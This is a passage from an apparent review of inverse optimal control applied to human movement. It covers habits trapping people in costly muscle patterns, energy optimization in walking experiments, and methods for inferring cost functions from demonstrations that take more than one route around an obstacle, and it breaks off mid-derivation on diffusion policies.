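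These habits pose a different problem for inverse optimal control than the vibration task does. Someone in the high band of co-contraction has to cross a ridge in the cost function to reach the low band. But someone using a virtually paralysed muscle could relax it slightly and save effort without moving the cursor. If the cost term for using the muscle at level m is wm², its slope is 2wm, which is zero for an active muscle only if w is zero. A local fit that treats each muscle as separately adjustable would therefore give w = 0, implying that people don't mind the effort. Assuming local optimality doesn't help here because these demonstrators are not at a local optimum of effort.

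### Good-enough solutions and slow learning

Loeb (2021), in *Learning to Use Muscles*, argues that the brain learns by trial and error, stores programs that work well enough, and recalls or blends them for similar tasks, rather than computing the best movement for each task. The brain has far too many possible commands to search exhaustively, so Loeb expects this process to get stuck in habits that are local minima.

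Loeb reviews a simulation of an arm with six muscles and 438 adjustable settings in its spinal circuits. Random adjustments always led to settings that produced realistic reaches with realistic energy use, but different starting points led to very different settings. Blending the settings for two targets to reach one in between worked well if one set had developed from the other, but unreliably if the learner had started afresh. Learners therefore have a practical reason to modify an old solution even if a better one exists.

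Habits can still change with long practice. A macaque that bent and straightened its elbow several hundred times a day used three muscles in similar proportions for the first week, then gradually shifted the work to the more economical ones. The human experiments lasted an hour or two, so they can't show that people would have kept their costly solutions for weeks.

Loeb also describes practice as a random walk in which each attempt depends on how well the last one went. A maximum entropy fit normally treats repeated demonstrations as independent, so it can make a learner's search look like a stable preference. Loeb concedes that movement data may be too noisy to distinguish good-enough behaviour from optimal behaviour, which would make both theories hard to refute.

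A recent model may explain why a learner might miss an improvement that requires only small changes. Dal'Bello, Berger and colleagues (2026), in *A modular architecture for trial-by-trial learning of redundant muscle activity patterns*, represent muscle activity as m = Wc. Each column of W is a synergy, a group of muscles that the brain activates together, and c gives the strength of each synergy. The muscles produce a force f = Hm, but the learner has only an estimate of H. After each attempt, the learner uses this estimate to adjust the synergies and their strengths, then improves the estimate. A small penalty gradually reduces muscle activity.

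Dal'Bello and colleagues tested the model on simulated surgeries that changed the direction in which muscles pulled. Like people in similar experiments, it learned quickly if the old synergies could still produce forces in every direction, and slowly if they couldn't. When the researchers prevented the model from updating its estimate of H, it never learned the harder surgery, and its muscle activity and errors both increased. With a perfect estimate, it learned the harder surgery about as fast as the easier one.

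A demonstrator like this may be trying to improve but be wrong about which changes would help. The model matches the human results only qualitatively, and it concerns errors in force more than wasted effort. Still, it offers an explanation of de Rugy and colleagues' results that assumes people do care about effort. If people control muscles in groups, they can relax the useless muscle only by weakening the useful ones too or by learning a new grouping.

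### How the two assumptions interpret a trapped person

As the habitual far-side reaches past the cup showed, a global fit can mistake habit for preference. Another invented example allows a comparison with the local fit. Suppose that a task has two equally curved valleys and that the floor of the second costs 2 more than the floor of the first. Equal curvature makes the valleys equally wide, so only the difference in depth affects how often the maximum entropy model expects people to use each one. The expected share for the second valley is

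e⁻² / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.12, or 12%.

Now suppose that something once pushed the demonstrators into the second valley, and that 80% of their movements still use it. A global fit looks for the extra cost Δ that makes this share most likely:

e^(−Δ) / (1 + e^(−Δ)) = 0.8, so Δ = ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.39.

The fitted cost of the second valley is 1.39 lower than that of the first, but its true cost is 2 higher. If the valleys differ only in effort, the fitted weight on effort will be negative, as if people preferred more effort.

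In the vibration experiment, this inference would depend on the order of the trials. In the tapering version, five of the ten people first chose the high band and five chose the low band, which would imply no difference in cost. In the first version, everyone stayed in the high band after being forced into it, so in a fit to those free trials, the estimated cost of the high band would fall without limit relative to that of the low band. A fit to the free trials that followed the forced low-band trials would favor the low band in the same way. The same five people provided both sets of data, and the effort each band required hadn't changed.

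Under the local assumption, the fit doesn't get the sign of the difference in depth wrong, because it doesn't estimate the difference. The difference adds the same amount to every movement in the second valley, so it drops out of the local likelihood, as the blocked view of the phone does.

### Inferring a large saving from small ones

The local fit can recover the missing difference if the same feature accounts for costs within a valley and between valleys. Effort in the vibration task is such a feature. Consider a simplified version with invented numbers, and let a be co-contraction in units of 10 percentage points. The swing is smallest at a = 3 in the low band and at a = 7 in the high band. Near either of these levels, which we call p, the cost is

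C(a) = wa + ½q(a − p)².

The first term penalizes effort and the second penalizes a larger swing. The minimum is at a = p − w/q, so people who dislike effort settle slightly below the steadiest level.

Suppose every demonstrator is stuck in the high band, with an average co-contraction of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The spread gives a curvature of q = 1/1² = 1. The average is 0.5 below the steadiest level, so w = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Moving to the low band would save four units of effort without changing the swing, so the fit gives the high band an extra cost of 4 × 0.5 = 2, which is the correct difference even though no demonstrator used the low band.

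This extrapolation magnifies errors. With 100 independent demonstrations, the estimate of 2 would have a standard error of about 0.5. The estimate also depends on the formula for effort. If effort grew with the square of co-contraction, the same average and spread would imply a difference of about 1.3.

The results of Ganesh and colleagues support the first step of this inference, because people gave up some steadiness to save effort, but they don't give a precise weight. Co-contraction was falling throughout the trial, and people may not have had time to settle at a final level. If so, their average co-contraction was higher than that level, and a local fit would underestimate how much they cared about effort.

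The method fails if an important feature is present in only one valley. Suppose that having a relaxed wrist shaken is unpleasant, which adds 3 to the cost of the low band and nothing to the high band. The low band now costs 1 more than the high band, so people in the high band have good reason to stay there. Their movements don't reflect the discomfort they are avoiding, so the local fit would still estimate that the low band costs 2 less, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that these people were trapped in the high band.

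In this case, the global estimate of −1.39 would be closer to the actual difference of −1. Some demonstrations in the low band might correct the local fit, but only if the discomfort varied with co-contraction there.

### Habit as a cost

These people may instead have kept their solution because changing to a new one is itself costly, not because they were trapped. Researchers have considered this idea in studies of posture. People who open a column of drawers from top to bottom keep their palms turned further down than people who start at the bottom, so their posture at the middle drawers depends on the order. *Which factors influence plan reuse in a sequential posture selection task?* describes the hypothesis that people modify their previous plan because making a new one takes mental effort. *A Simple Model to Estimate the Percentage of Motor Plan Reuse* favours a similar explanation,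 but notes that dynamic systems theory can also formally account for the persistence.

In the two-valley example, let s be the cost of leaving the valley the person used last. For someone in the costlier valley, staying costs 2 and leaving costs s. If 80% stay, then s − 2 = ln 4, so s is about 3.39. The global fit had no separate term for this switching cost, so its answer of −1.39 is the true difference of 2 minus s.

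Data from people who start in the costlier valley give only s − Δ, which isn't enough to find s or Δ separately. Data from people who start in the cheaper valley give s + Δ. In the example, 99.5% of them should stay there. The two sets of data together determine s and Δ, so an experiment like the wrist task, which starts the same people in both places, could measure the cost of switching. In the first version, though, everyone stayed where they started both times. This suggests that s was much larger than Δ but doesn't give a value for either.

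People in both the tapering version and the follow-up changed their co-contraction to return to a level they remembered. A cost for changing current muscle activity can't alone explain this, because it would have kept people in the tapering version in their assigned band and people in the follow-up at a level that was working. The cost would have to be for departing from the remembered level, so an analyst would need to know the demonstrator's history as well as the movement.

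If any repeated behaviour is assigned a low cost because it is familiar, no evidence of persistence can count against global optimality. De Rugy and colleagues make the related point that data used to infer a cost can't also test whether the behaviour is optimal. A habit cost is more informative if it has a limit. *Shifts of the point-of-change can be attributed to a lower mechanical cost* notes that when people choose between two grips, they reuse the previous one only within a "range of indifference". Outside that range, mechanical cost determines the choice. The wrist results are harder to explain with a limited habit cost, because 40 percentage points of co-contraction is a large difference in effort, though the energy used by a few forearm muscles may be too small to matter much.

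A habit term is clearly useful for predicting what a person will do next. When an engineer transfers the person's cost function to a robot, the habit term should be separate so that the engineer can remove it after fitting, since the robot has no habit to preserve. Leaving it out of the fit would be worse, because the other weights would absorb its effect.

### From a vibrating wrist to a moving arm

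The wrist task involved very little movement. Ganesh and colleagues call it "essentially isometric" and say it isn't clear how the effect would carry over to tasks in which the body's own dynamics matter. Their rough illustration is the high jump, in which athletes had refined the straddle technique for years before Dick Fosbury introduced a very different style that took less effort. But athletes also copy their rivals, so a sport can escape a local optimum that traps most of the individuals in it.

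Ordinary movements provide better evidence of persistence. *Inverse hysteresis effects in a real and virtual environment* cites studies that found it in people's choice of posture, choice of arm and reaching paths. Tamarin monkeys reaching for marshmallow also kept using the arm they had started with as the food moved across the middle.

In *The central nervous system does not minimize energy cost in arm movements* (2010), people moved a robot handle through a force field that made their usual path take a lot of energy. They kept to that path even after practising the one that took the least energy. In the wrist task, by contrast, a few forced trials were enough to change what people did next. Perhaps a lifetime of reaching creates a habit too strong for a short experiment to override, or people were minimising something other than energy.

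Kistemaker, Wong and Gribble (2014), in *The cost of moving optimally*, argue for the second explanation. They used a similar force field. Costs based on muscle effort, fatigue or torque predicted that people would shift their paths to the right by 8 to 134 mm, depending on the cost and the strength of the field, but the actual shifts were under 2 mm. When the experimenters distorted the display to make the hand's path look curved, people changed their movements by 4 to 10 mm to make the path look straighter. A cost based on both seen and felt jerk predicted these changes well.

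Kistemaker and colleagues also found that the best path in their model changed gradually as the force field grew stronger, with no sign of a separate local minimum. People should therefore have been able to reach it through small energy-saving changes, which is evidence against their being stuck in a local minimum. Their response to the display also shows that their paths weren't completely fixed. But they may still have had a habit of moving in visibly straight lines. Jerk and energy may not be fully separate objectives either. *The energetic basis for smooth human arm movements* (Wong, Cluff and colleagues, 2021) found that jerkier movements use more metabolic energy, so a fitted weight on jerk may partly reflect a preference for saving energy.

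Longer practice doesn't necessarily lead to the lowest-energy path. Jana, Condro and colleagues (2025), in *Energy constraints determine the selection of reaching movement trajectories in macaque monkeys*, followed two monkeys through 20 and 42 sessions over several months. The monkeys' paths stayed in a range where small changes had little effect on kinetic energy, though not necessarily where it was lowest. The cost has almost no slope in that range, so a local fit would reveal little about the weight on energy. Moving an arm also takes little energy compared with moving the whole body, so walkers have more to gain from finding a solution that uses less energy.

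## Whether walkers find the gait that costs least energy

Experimenters can measure the energy that walking uses, so they can check whether people have found an optimum instead of assuming that they have. On a treadmill, people settle at the step rate that uses the least energy, even after a robotic device changes which rate that is. But most of them need help to find it, and in other settings people have found it only partly or not at all.

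### Measuring a cost landscape

To measure how energy use depends on step rate, an experimenter has someone walk on a treadmill in time with a metronome while a machine analyses their breath. The experimenter calculates energy use by adding 16.48 joules for each millilitre of oxygen consumed and 4.48 joules for each millilitre of carbon dioxide produced. Energy use takes a few minutes to level off, so the person walks at each rate for about five minutes and the experimenter uses only the last two or three. Plotting energy use against step rate gives a curve called a cost landscape.

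McAllister, Chen and Selinger (2025), in *Behavioural energetics in human locomotion*, review decades of energy measurements. In ordinary level walking, people's preferred speed, step rate and step width are all close to the values that minimize energy use. The evidence is least clear for speed, because energy per metre can be counted with or without the energy the body uses at rest. Including it raises the speed that minimizes energy per metre, since a slower walk takes more time. Most studies find that people prefer the speed that minimizes this total, but some find that they prefer the speed that minimizes the energy of walking alone. Step rate gives a cleaner test because, at a fixed speed, the resting energy is the same for every step rate and can't affect which one uses the least energy.

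Croft, Schroeder and Bertram (2019), in *The Landscape of Movement Control in Locomotion*, describe a landscape with two dimensions, based on ten people who walked at many combinations of speed v and step rate f. The energy per metre, E(v, f), is shaped like a bowl. Since speed is step length times step rate, fixing any one of the three leaves one free choice, and the cheapest option satisfies a different equation in each case:

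- on a treadmill, which fixes speed, ∂E/∂f = 0;
- along a corridor with a metronome, which fixes step rate, ∂E/∂v = 0;
- over floor markers, which fix step length, v ∂E/∂v + f ∂E/∂f = 0.

These equations trace three different curves across the bowl, and people's choices resemble the appropriate curve in each case. Someone who had memorised one step rate for each speed would follow the same curve every time.

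### Mixing walking and running

Walkers also find optima that require a large change of behaviour. In an invented example, someone has to average 2.25 metres per second, which is fast for walking and slow for running. Either gait uses 9 watts per kilogram of body weight at that speed, while walking at 1.5 m/s uses 4 and running at 3 m/s uses 12. Spending half the time walking at 1.5 m/s and half running at 3 m/s gives the required average speed for 8 watts per kilogram. The mix saves energy because the combined energy curve is nonconvex. It has a peak-like kink where the walking and running curves cross, and a straight line joining points on either side of the kink passes below it.

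In *Walking, Running, and Resting Under Time, Distance, and Average Speed Constraints*, Long and Srinivasan (2013) used this argument to explain why people mix walking and running over short distances. In *Overground gait transitions are not sharp but involve gradually changing walk–run mixtures*, Baker, Long and Srinivasan (2025) tested longer distances. They gave 14 people a countdown watch and asked them to cover 800 or 2,400 metres on a running track, arriving exactly on time. When the required average speed was 2.24 or 2.62 m/s, people mixed walking and running in 90% of trials. The share of running rose gradually with the required speed and reached half at about 2.5 m/s. Most people went straight from a fairly slow walk to a clearly faster run, skipping the speeds in between.

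Steady walking at 2.25 m/s is a local optimum in the invented example if the walking curve is convex. Small variations in speed then use more energy, and a few seconds of running would save less energy than switching gaits uses. People who mix gaits have therefore found a better solution that small changes to steady walking wouldn't lead to, unlike the people in the wrist experiment who stayed with the worse solution. The track experiment doesn't show that people can find such a solution quickly, because they may have learned it over years of hurrying to appointments. It also doesn't show that they find the exact optimum. Baker and colleagues calculated that a broad range of speeds and running times would use only 1% or 2% more energy than the best combination.

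### Moving the optimum

A preferred gait that matches the energy minimum could result from evolution or a lifetime of practice. *Humans Can Continuously Optimize Energetic Cost during Walking* (Selinger, O'Connor and colleagues, 2015) tests whether people can find a new minimum. Participants walked on a treadmill at a constant 1.25 m/s, wearing motorised knee braces whose resistance depended on step rate. In one condition, resistance increased with step rate, which moved the energy minimum to a lower step rate. In the other, resistance decreased with step rate, which moved the minimum to a higher one.

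For the first 12 minutes after the resistance came on, people kept their old step rate, though small changes would have saved energy. The experimenters then had them spend 15 minutes trying fast and slow steps, partly in time with a metronome. When people could choose again, they moved towards the step rate that used the least energy. On average, their step rate fell by 5.7% in the first condition, which saved 8.1% of the energy they had been using, and rose by 6.9% in the second, which saved 4.0%. The experimenters also measured energy use at rates 5% above and below these and found no further saving.

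The step rate with the least resistance was different from the one that used the least energy. When a metronome had held people at a low-resistance rate and then stopped, they moved within seconds to a rate with more resistance and lower energy use. This shows that they weren't just avoiding resistance, and they had apparently learned which rate used the least energy. They also kept the new rate for minutes after the resistance went off, when it no longer used the least energy. Croft and colleagues suggest that people had little reason to look for a rate that used even less energy because walking had suddenly become easier.

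### What starts the search

Selinger, Wong and colleagues (2019), in *How humans initiate energy optimization and converge on their optimal gaits*, investigated which part of this experience mattered. They studied 36 people, using only the condition that favoured slower steps. Six adapted without prompting during the first 12 minutes, slowing their steps by an average of 8.0%. The other 30 kept roughly their old rate.

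Before the resistance came on, the six had varied their step rates more from step to step, with a standard deviation of 1.5% compared with 1.1% for the others. This might have helped them notice that slower steps took less energy. But across all 36 people, this variability accounted for only 22% of the differences in how far they adapted.

The 30 who hadn't adapted then tried other step rates. Those who had just been stepping slowly, and so using less energy, began to adapt when they could choose their own rate. Those who had just been stepping fast went back to their old rate within seconds. A third group followed a metronome that moved smoothly through the whole range and back to their old rate, and they didn't adapt either. So it wasn't enough to experience a range of rates that included the optimum. People seemed to need to choose freely while they were at a rate that used less energy.

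A person who kept walking slowly after the metronome stopped might simply be repeating their last movement, as people did in the wrist experiment. The metronome test could distinguish repetition from optimization because its slowest rate was 15% below the old one, well past the optimum. Four people whose first experience was at this rate sped up again over tens of seconds and settled at 6.6% below their old rate, close to the optimum, as a local search would predict. By the end of the experiment, people went to the new optimum within seconds from either direction.

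Selinger and colleagues modelled this as learning from the energy used at each step. Let Q(a) be the walker's estimate of the cost of step rate a. After a step with measured cost r, the estimate changes to

Q(a) + α(r − Q(a)),

where α sets the speed of learning. A model that always learns this way finds the new optimum unprompted, like the six. In a second model, a step at the usual rate that costs more than expected raises the estimates for all rates equally. The usual rate therefore still looks best, much as if the walker blamed the extra effort on the conditions. This model starts learning about individual rates only after experiencing one that costs less than the usual rate. It reproduces the behaviour of the other 30, but the experimenters had to assume that the time at slow rates was enough to start the search. They don't know how long or how large a saving people need.

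### Outdoors and under a pull at the waist

If people adapt their gait once they notice an energy saving, more varied steps or a steeper cost landscape should help them adapt. Two experiments tested this, and neither found that people adapted unprompted.

In *Is natural variability in gait sufficient to initiate spontaneous energy optimization*, Wong, Selinger and Donelan (2019) had ten people wear the knee braces outdoors. On winding, sloping paths, their step rates varied 3.7 times as much as on a treadmill. They took an average of 451 steps within 2% of the lowest-energy gait, which used 8% less energy than their usual one. Yet their average step rate barely changed, from 121.7 steps a minute at the start to 121.9 after 20 minutes and two kilometres.

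In *Increasing the gradient of energetic cost does not initiate adaptation*, Simha, Wong and colleagues (2021) used cables to pull 11 treadmill walkers forward or backward at the waist, depending on their step rate. This made energy use change more steeply with step rate. With the steepest gradient, ordinary variation of one standard deviation either way changed energy use by 10.2%, but the walkers still didn't adapt. With an intermediate gradient, they moved part of the way to the optimum after a metronome held them at a lower-energy step rate for five minutes. The optimum was about 6.1 standard deviations below their original rate, and they settled at 1.41 below it. They were already 0.74 below it before the metronome started, so only about half of this shift followed the forced experience.

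Wong and colleagues suspect that people couldn't tell which aspect of their gait was saving energy. Speed, slope and step rate changed together outdoors, and slower steps may not have saved energy downhill. People may also have cared more about something else, such as stability. The two explanations predict the same step rate during the experiment but imply different cost functions.

### Gaits that use more energy than necessary

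People also use more energy than necessary in some familiar movements. In one study that McAllister and colleagues review, the pedalling rate that used the least energy was about half the rate cyclists preferred, though the difference in energy use was only about 5%. Cyclists may be trying to avoid tiring individual muscles. In another study, people chose walking uphill over walking in a crouch, which used less energy overall but strained particular muscles.

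People walking downhill use less energy when an experimenter asks them to relax. A model of walking suggests that the relaxed gait is less stable, so people may normally use the extra energy to walk more safely. No known instruction lowers the energy that healthy people use on level ground.

On a split-belt treadmill, one leg's belt moves faster than the other's. People limp at first, then over several minutes make their steps equal in length, and their energy use falls as they do. Sánchez, Park and Finley (2017), in *Evidence of Energetic Optimization during Adaptation Differs*, tested whether equal steps used the least energy by having 30 people match seven levels of step-length asymmetry. Equal steps added 0.66 watts per kilogram to the energy used with both belts at the same speed, while each person's lowest-energy gait added an average of 0.40. The lowest of seven noisy measurements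 tends to be low partly by chance, so this gap is probably an overestimate. But the lowest-energy gait usually had longer steps on the fast belt, which chance doesn't explain.

Equal steps minimised a measure that combined energy use with the forces of braking and pushing off. People might minimise this combination, but the researchers chose it after finding that neither measure alone favoured equal steps, so a test on new behaviour would be more convincing. When other experimenters made uneven steps more economical by linking them to treadmill speed, people gave up equal steps, so they don't seem to value symmetry above everything else.

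### How the stage of learning changes the inferred cost

An analyst who fitted costs to people wearing knee braces would get different answers before and after they adapted. In a simplified illustration, let a be the percentage change from the old step rate. Suppose the energy minimum is at a = −6, and the analyst also allows for a preference for the old rate itself:

C(a) = w₁(a + 6)² + w₂a².

At a local optimum, the slope 2w₁(a + 6) + 2w₂a must be zero. Before adapting, people walk at a = 0, which requires w₁ = 0, so the analyst concludes that they care only about keeping their old rate. After adapting, they walk at a = −6, which requires w₂ = 0, and they now seem to care only about energy. For several minutes after the braces switch off, they would seem to prefer unusually slow steps for their own sake.

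Assuming only local optimality doesn't help here, just as it didn't with the habitual muscle patterns. Ordinary walking data can't separate w₁ from w₂, however much there is, because without the braces both terms are smallest at a = 0.

Combining data from people at different stages creates another error. In the 2019 experiment, six people averaged −8.0% and 30 averaged +0.8% after the first 12 minutes, so the overall average was about −0.7%. Fitting the illustrative cost to that average would make w₂ about eight times w₁, which describes neither group.

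Even after people adapt, the fitted weight on energy may partly reflect a related quantity, total muscle activity. McAllister and colleagues note that muscle activity is usually lowest at about the same gait as energy use, and that the nervous system might use it as a quick estimate of energy use. An engineer predicting behaviour with a new device would need to know whether people were minimising energy use or muscle activity.

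### Slow learners and people with other objectives

Repeated measurement can reveal slow learning if the gait is still changing. The six people who adapted unprompted in 2019 did so with a time constant of 66 seconds, completing about 63% of the change in that time. A single average over those minutes would have hidden this gradual change. But a steady gait doesn't show that learning is over, since the other 30 people had steady gaits for 12 minutes and could still adapt. A changing gait doesn't always indicate learning either. Cyclists' preferred pedalling rates move towards the economical rate on long rides, perhaps because they are learning or because saving energy matters more as they tire.

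Making people try a gait that uses less energy is more informative. The experimenter holds someone at such a gait for a few minutes, preferably beyond the optimum, and then lets them choose. If they settle at the optimum, they probably cared about energy before but hadn't found the gait that used least. If they return to their old gait, they may have another objective, though they may also have failed to work out what made walking easier.

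Simha and colleagues' results are hard to interpret for this reason. The slower part of their walkers' adaptation had an average time constant of about 190 seconds, so roughly 79% of the change should have happened within five minutes. This suggests that people were not heading for the energy minimum, but the time constants varied widely between individuals. Longer trials could show whether they eventually reached it.

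If people still prefer the old gait after long experience of one that uses less energy, an experimenter can vary the suspected objective directly, for example by adding a handrail for downhill walking and checking whether people relax. An analyst can also include the other objective in the function being minimized from the start, as *Optimization of energy and time predicts dynamic speeds for human walking* does by adding a penalty for the time a walk takes. If someone knows about the lower-energy gait and still rejects it, the extra energy they use puts a lower limit on how much they value the other objective.

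## Paths that pass an obstacle on either side

Walkers going round a pillar may split into two groups, whereas walkers on a treadmill vary around a single step rate. In an invented example, half the walkers pass 1 metre to the left of the pillar's centre and half pass 1 metre to the right, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres within each group. A Gaussian fitted to all the positions has a mean of 0, the middle of the pillar. Its variance is 1² + 0.2² = 1.04 square metres, the squared distance between each group's mean and the overall mean plus the variance within each group.

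The curvature of the fitted cost is one over this variance, or 1/1.04 ≈ 0.96, while the curvature for either group alone is 1/0.04 = 25. An analyst would conclude that people want to walk through the pillar and that precision matters 26 times less to them than it does.

### Which methods average the two sides

Models with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost have only one peak, so they make this mistake if they fit all the demonstrations around one reference path. Models that summarise the demonstrations as a single Gaussian over trajectories make the same mistake.

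Levine and Koltun's 2012 method uses a Laplace approximation that expands the cost separately around each demonstration, so it doesn't average paths. But its partition function omits paths on the other side of the pillar. If the costs on the two sides are mirror images, the full partition function is exactly twice the local one. The local log-likelihood is then too high by ln 2 for every demonstration, whatever the weights, so the best-fitting weights don't change.

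The omission matters when the relative mass of the valleys depends on the weights. Suppose the only feature is extra path length, with weight w, and the left route is longer. Let u be the distance from the best path on the same side, and let the extra length be ½u² on the right and 1 + ½u² on the left, in arbitrary units. Both valleys have curvature w, but the minimum cost is higher by w in the left one. The full partition function is larger than the local one by a factor of 1 + e^(−w) for a demonstration on the right and 1 + e^w for one on the left.

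If half the walkers pass on each side and the average of u² is 0.5, the local fit gives w = 1/0.5 = 2. The full fit gives w ≈ 1.03 because it also accounts for the many walkers who took the long way. Leaving out the other valley therefore nearly doubles the estimated weight.

Which fit is better depends on how people chose their side. With w = 2, the full model predicts that 12% of walkers go left. If 12% do, the two fits agree, because the local formula amounts to the probability of a path given its side. So if people compare the two sides, the local fit does not use the information in that choice and can be further off in a small sample, but it approaches the right weight as the data grow. If half the walkers go left out of habit, the local fit gives the right weight and the full fit is distorted.

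### A mixture over ways of passing

Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues (2016), in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled the choice of side separately from the shape of the path. They studied pedestrians avoiding obstacles and one another, and sorted the joint paths of everyone in an encounter into classes. Two joint paths are in the same class if one could bend gradually into the other without a collision. The probability of a joint path x in class ψ is

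p(x) = P(ψ) · p_ψ(x).

Within each class, p_ψ is a maximum entropy model with features for travel time, speed, acceleration, and closeness to people and obstacles. Its weights are the same in every class. P(ψ) is another maximum entropy model with its own weights. Its features include the side on which people pass each other, whether anyone walks through a group, and the cost of the best path in the class.

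The choice of side therefore has its own parameters. If it depended only on the cost of the best path on each side, with a weight of 1, and the valleys were equally wide, the mixture would be the ordinary maximum entropy model. A smaller weight on that cost describes people who choose their side less carefully than they shape their path. A weight on the side itself can represent a custom of passing on the right. In the example above, the mixture could keep w = 2 and still put half the walkers on the longer side.

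To fit the weights, Kretzschmar and colleagues needed sample paths from every class. A sampler that moves in small steps would rarely get through the near-collisions that separate the classes, so they started a separate chain of samples at the best path in each class. To limit the number of classes, they included only those with the shortest paths.

Kretzschmar and colleagues used two datasets. In one, four people spent an hour walking between newspaper articles that they had to read and memorise, which led to 81 encounters. The other contains 71 encounters among three to five pedestrians at a hotel entrance. In five-fold cross-validation, the mixture predicted people's positions more accurately than three alternatives: an earlier method by Kuderer and colleagues, a model that treats pedestrians as pushed by social forces, and a collision-avoidance rule called reciprocal velocity obstacles.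 It also came closest to the average features of the held-out paths, but Kretzschmar and colleagues acknowledge that this measure favours their method.

Ten people then watched animations and judged whether each one showed real pedestrians. They accepted as real 79% of the human recordings, 68% of the mixture's paths, 40% of those from the method of Kuderer and colleagues and 35% of those from the social forces model. This supports the mixture as a model of how people move. It is weaker evidence about their cost functions, because the separate side parameters can produce realistic proportions of paths on each side whatever people's reasons for choosing a side.

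The method of Kuderer and colleagues considered several classes but represented each by its single best path. Kretzschmar and colleagues found that this favours highly unlikely classes, and the invented example shows why. Suppose walkers follow the full model with w = 2. Then 12% take the long way, which adds 0.12 to the average extra length, and ordinary variation around the best paths adds another 0.25. A model that contains only the two best paths, with extra lengths of 0 and 1, can match the total of 0.37 only if 37% of walkers take the long way. Its weight is then about 0.54 instead of 2, because the choice between valleys has to account for the small variations within each valley.

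### Putting the alternatives on a graph

Byravan, Monfort and colleagues (2015), in *Graph-Based Inverse Optimal Control for Robot Manipulation*, kept the ordinary maximum entropy model but restricted the alternatives to paths on a graph, where the partition function can be computed exactly. They argue that people who dislike a planner's path usually object to a coarse choice, such as the direction of approach, rather than to a lack of smoothness. They also point out that a cost learned around a demonstrated path is hard to use in a new situation, because nobody knows which reference path to start from.

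Byravan and colleagues built graphs of the postures of a seven-joint robot arm. They placed 21 points along the straight line between the starting and final postures, sampled 210,000 postures around these points, and connected each posture to its 15 nearest neighbours. The samples spread most widely near the middle of the line, where demonstrations vary most. They then replaced each demonstration with a nearby path on the graph and fitted the weights to those paths. The graph doesn't depend on the demonstrations, so they could build one for a new scene in the same way. Finally, they sampled paths from the fitted model and smoothed them with a local optimizer that used the learned cost.

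The researchers collected about 50 demonstrations for each of three tasks: approaching an object from a given side, carrying a can upright, and carrying a cup upright without passing over a laptop. They held out 30% for testing. The table gives the results for the laptop task. CHOMP is a standard planner that did not use the demonstrations.

| Source of the path | Points in collision (%) | Average tilt (degrees) | Points above electronics (%) |
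|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.7 | 7.4 | 2.1 |
| CHOMP | 12.9 | 18.2 | 17.3 |
| Best graph path, not smoothed | 12.8 | 9.9 | 11.1 |
| Learned cost, optimized from random paths | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| Learned cost, optimized from the best graph path | 6.1 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Learned cost, optimized from 25 sampled graph paths | 4.0 | 5.3 | 1.2 |

Starting from several sampled paths worked best, but random starts did almost as well, so the graph seems to have mattered more for learning the cost than for planning with it.

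Byravan and colleagues also tested whether local fitting would have been enough. They ran the optimizer inside the learning loop and adjusted the weights to make its paths match the features of the demonstrations. The fit failed to converge when the optimizer started from a straight line or from many random paths, and when they used it to refine the cost that the graph method had already learned. They expected similar trouble with Levine and Koltun's method but didn't run it.

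That expectation may be wrong, at least about the cause. Levine and Koltun's formula needs no planner during fitting, so it avoids the sudden jumps in features that occur when a small change in the weights makes a planner settle on a different local optimum. The formula would have had another problem, because the roughly 100 features in these tasks were all-or-nothing indicators, which have no slope. One kind of local fitting failed on hard tasks, but the experiment did not test the 2012 likelihood.

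A graph can also miss valleys in the cost. These graphs were densest around a straight line between two postures, so the partition function may omit a route that swings far from that line.

### Samplers that miss a side

For many robot tasks, nobody has a good enough model of the dynamics to build such a graph. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimated the partition function from movements that the robot actually made. If a controller produces M trajectories τ_j with probability density q(τ_j), then

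Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(−C(τ_j)) / q(τ_j).

Dividing by q corrects for sampling some regions more often than others. The estimate is most precise when q is proportional to exp(−C), but the analyst does not yet know C. Guided cost learning therefore alternates between estimating C and improving q. The robot makes some movements, and the algorithm uses them and the demonstrations to update the cost. The algorithm then improves the controller slightly under the new cost so that the next movements come from more relevant regions.

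In tests on a real robot with 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task, the controllers learned in this way placed a plate in a rack every time and poured 84.7% of the almonds from one cup into another. An earlier method that didn't adapt its sampler never placed the plate and poured 10% of the almonds. But a new controller optimized from scratch for the learned pouring cost got only 34% of the almonds into the cup. Finn and colleagues write that for complex skills the learned costs explain demonstrations "only locally", which they attribute to the choice of sampling distribution.

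That distribution was a single Gaussian over trajectories, so at the pillar it would probably concentrate on one side. If its mean were 1 metre to the left of the pillar's centre and its standard deviation were 0.2 metres, only about one sample in 3.5 million would land to the right of the centre. Finn and colleagues took five samples per round in their simulations. The formula for Z is correct in principle, but in practice the sampled estimate would leave out the right-hand valley.

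If any demonstrations are on the right, the fit can make them more probable by lowering the cost there, and the samples don't reflect the resulting increase in Z. The likelihood can then grow without limit. Finn and colleagues report that their objective often became unbounded with small batches, and they prevented this by adding the demonstrations to the samples.

This repair requires a value of q for the demonstrations, which Finn and colleagues estimated by fitting a single Gaussian to them. At the pillar, that Gaussian has a density of 0.24 per metre at the centre of each group, where the true density is about 1. Demonstrations on the side that the controller never visits would therefore get up to four times too much weight in the estimate of Z, and the fitted cost of passing there would be too high. The single Gaussian worked well in a test with 40 demonstrations of a point moving to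 a target from four starting positions, but the paths from each start formed only one group.

Without demonstrations on the right, the error is harder to notice. It may appear only when a planner that searches more widely finds an untested route there with a low learned cost.

*Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* builds on the same sampled estimate, so the problem is still current. Using a separate sampler for each valley would help. *Beyond Pure Sampling* (2026) uses a related idea to choose controls rather than infer costs. It approximates the cost around several trajectories and adds up the exponentials. Adding the Laplace approximations for both sides of the pillar would restore the missing ln 2, if the analyst has found both valleys.

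### Costs from diffusion policies

Robots now often learn from demonstrations with diffusion policies, neural networks that generate an action by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting it towards what the demonstrators did. These policies can represent action distributions with several peaks, so they don't steer into the pillar. In 2026, two groups used them to infer cost functions.

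Their methods rest on a short derivation. In state s, a maximum entropy demonstrator chooses action a with probability exp(−J(s, a))/Z(s), where J is the cost of the action plus the cost of what follows. Taking the logarithm and differentiating with respect to the action removes Z(s), which doesn't depend on a:

∇ₐ log p(a | s) = −∇ₐ J(s, a).

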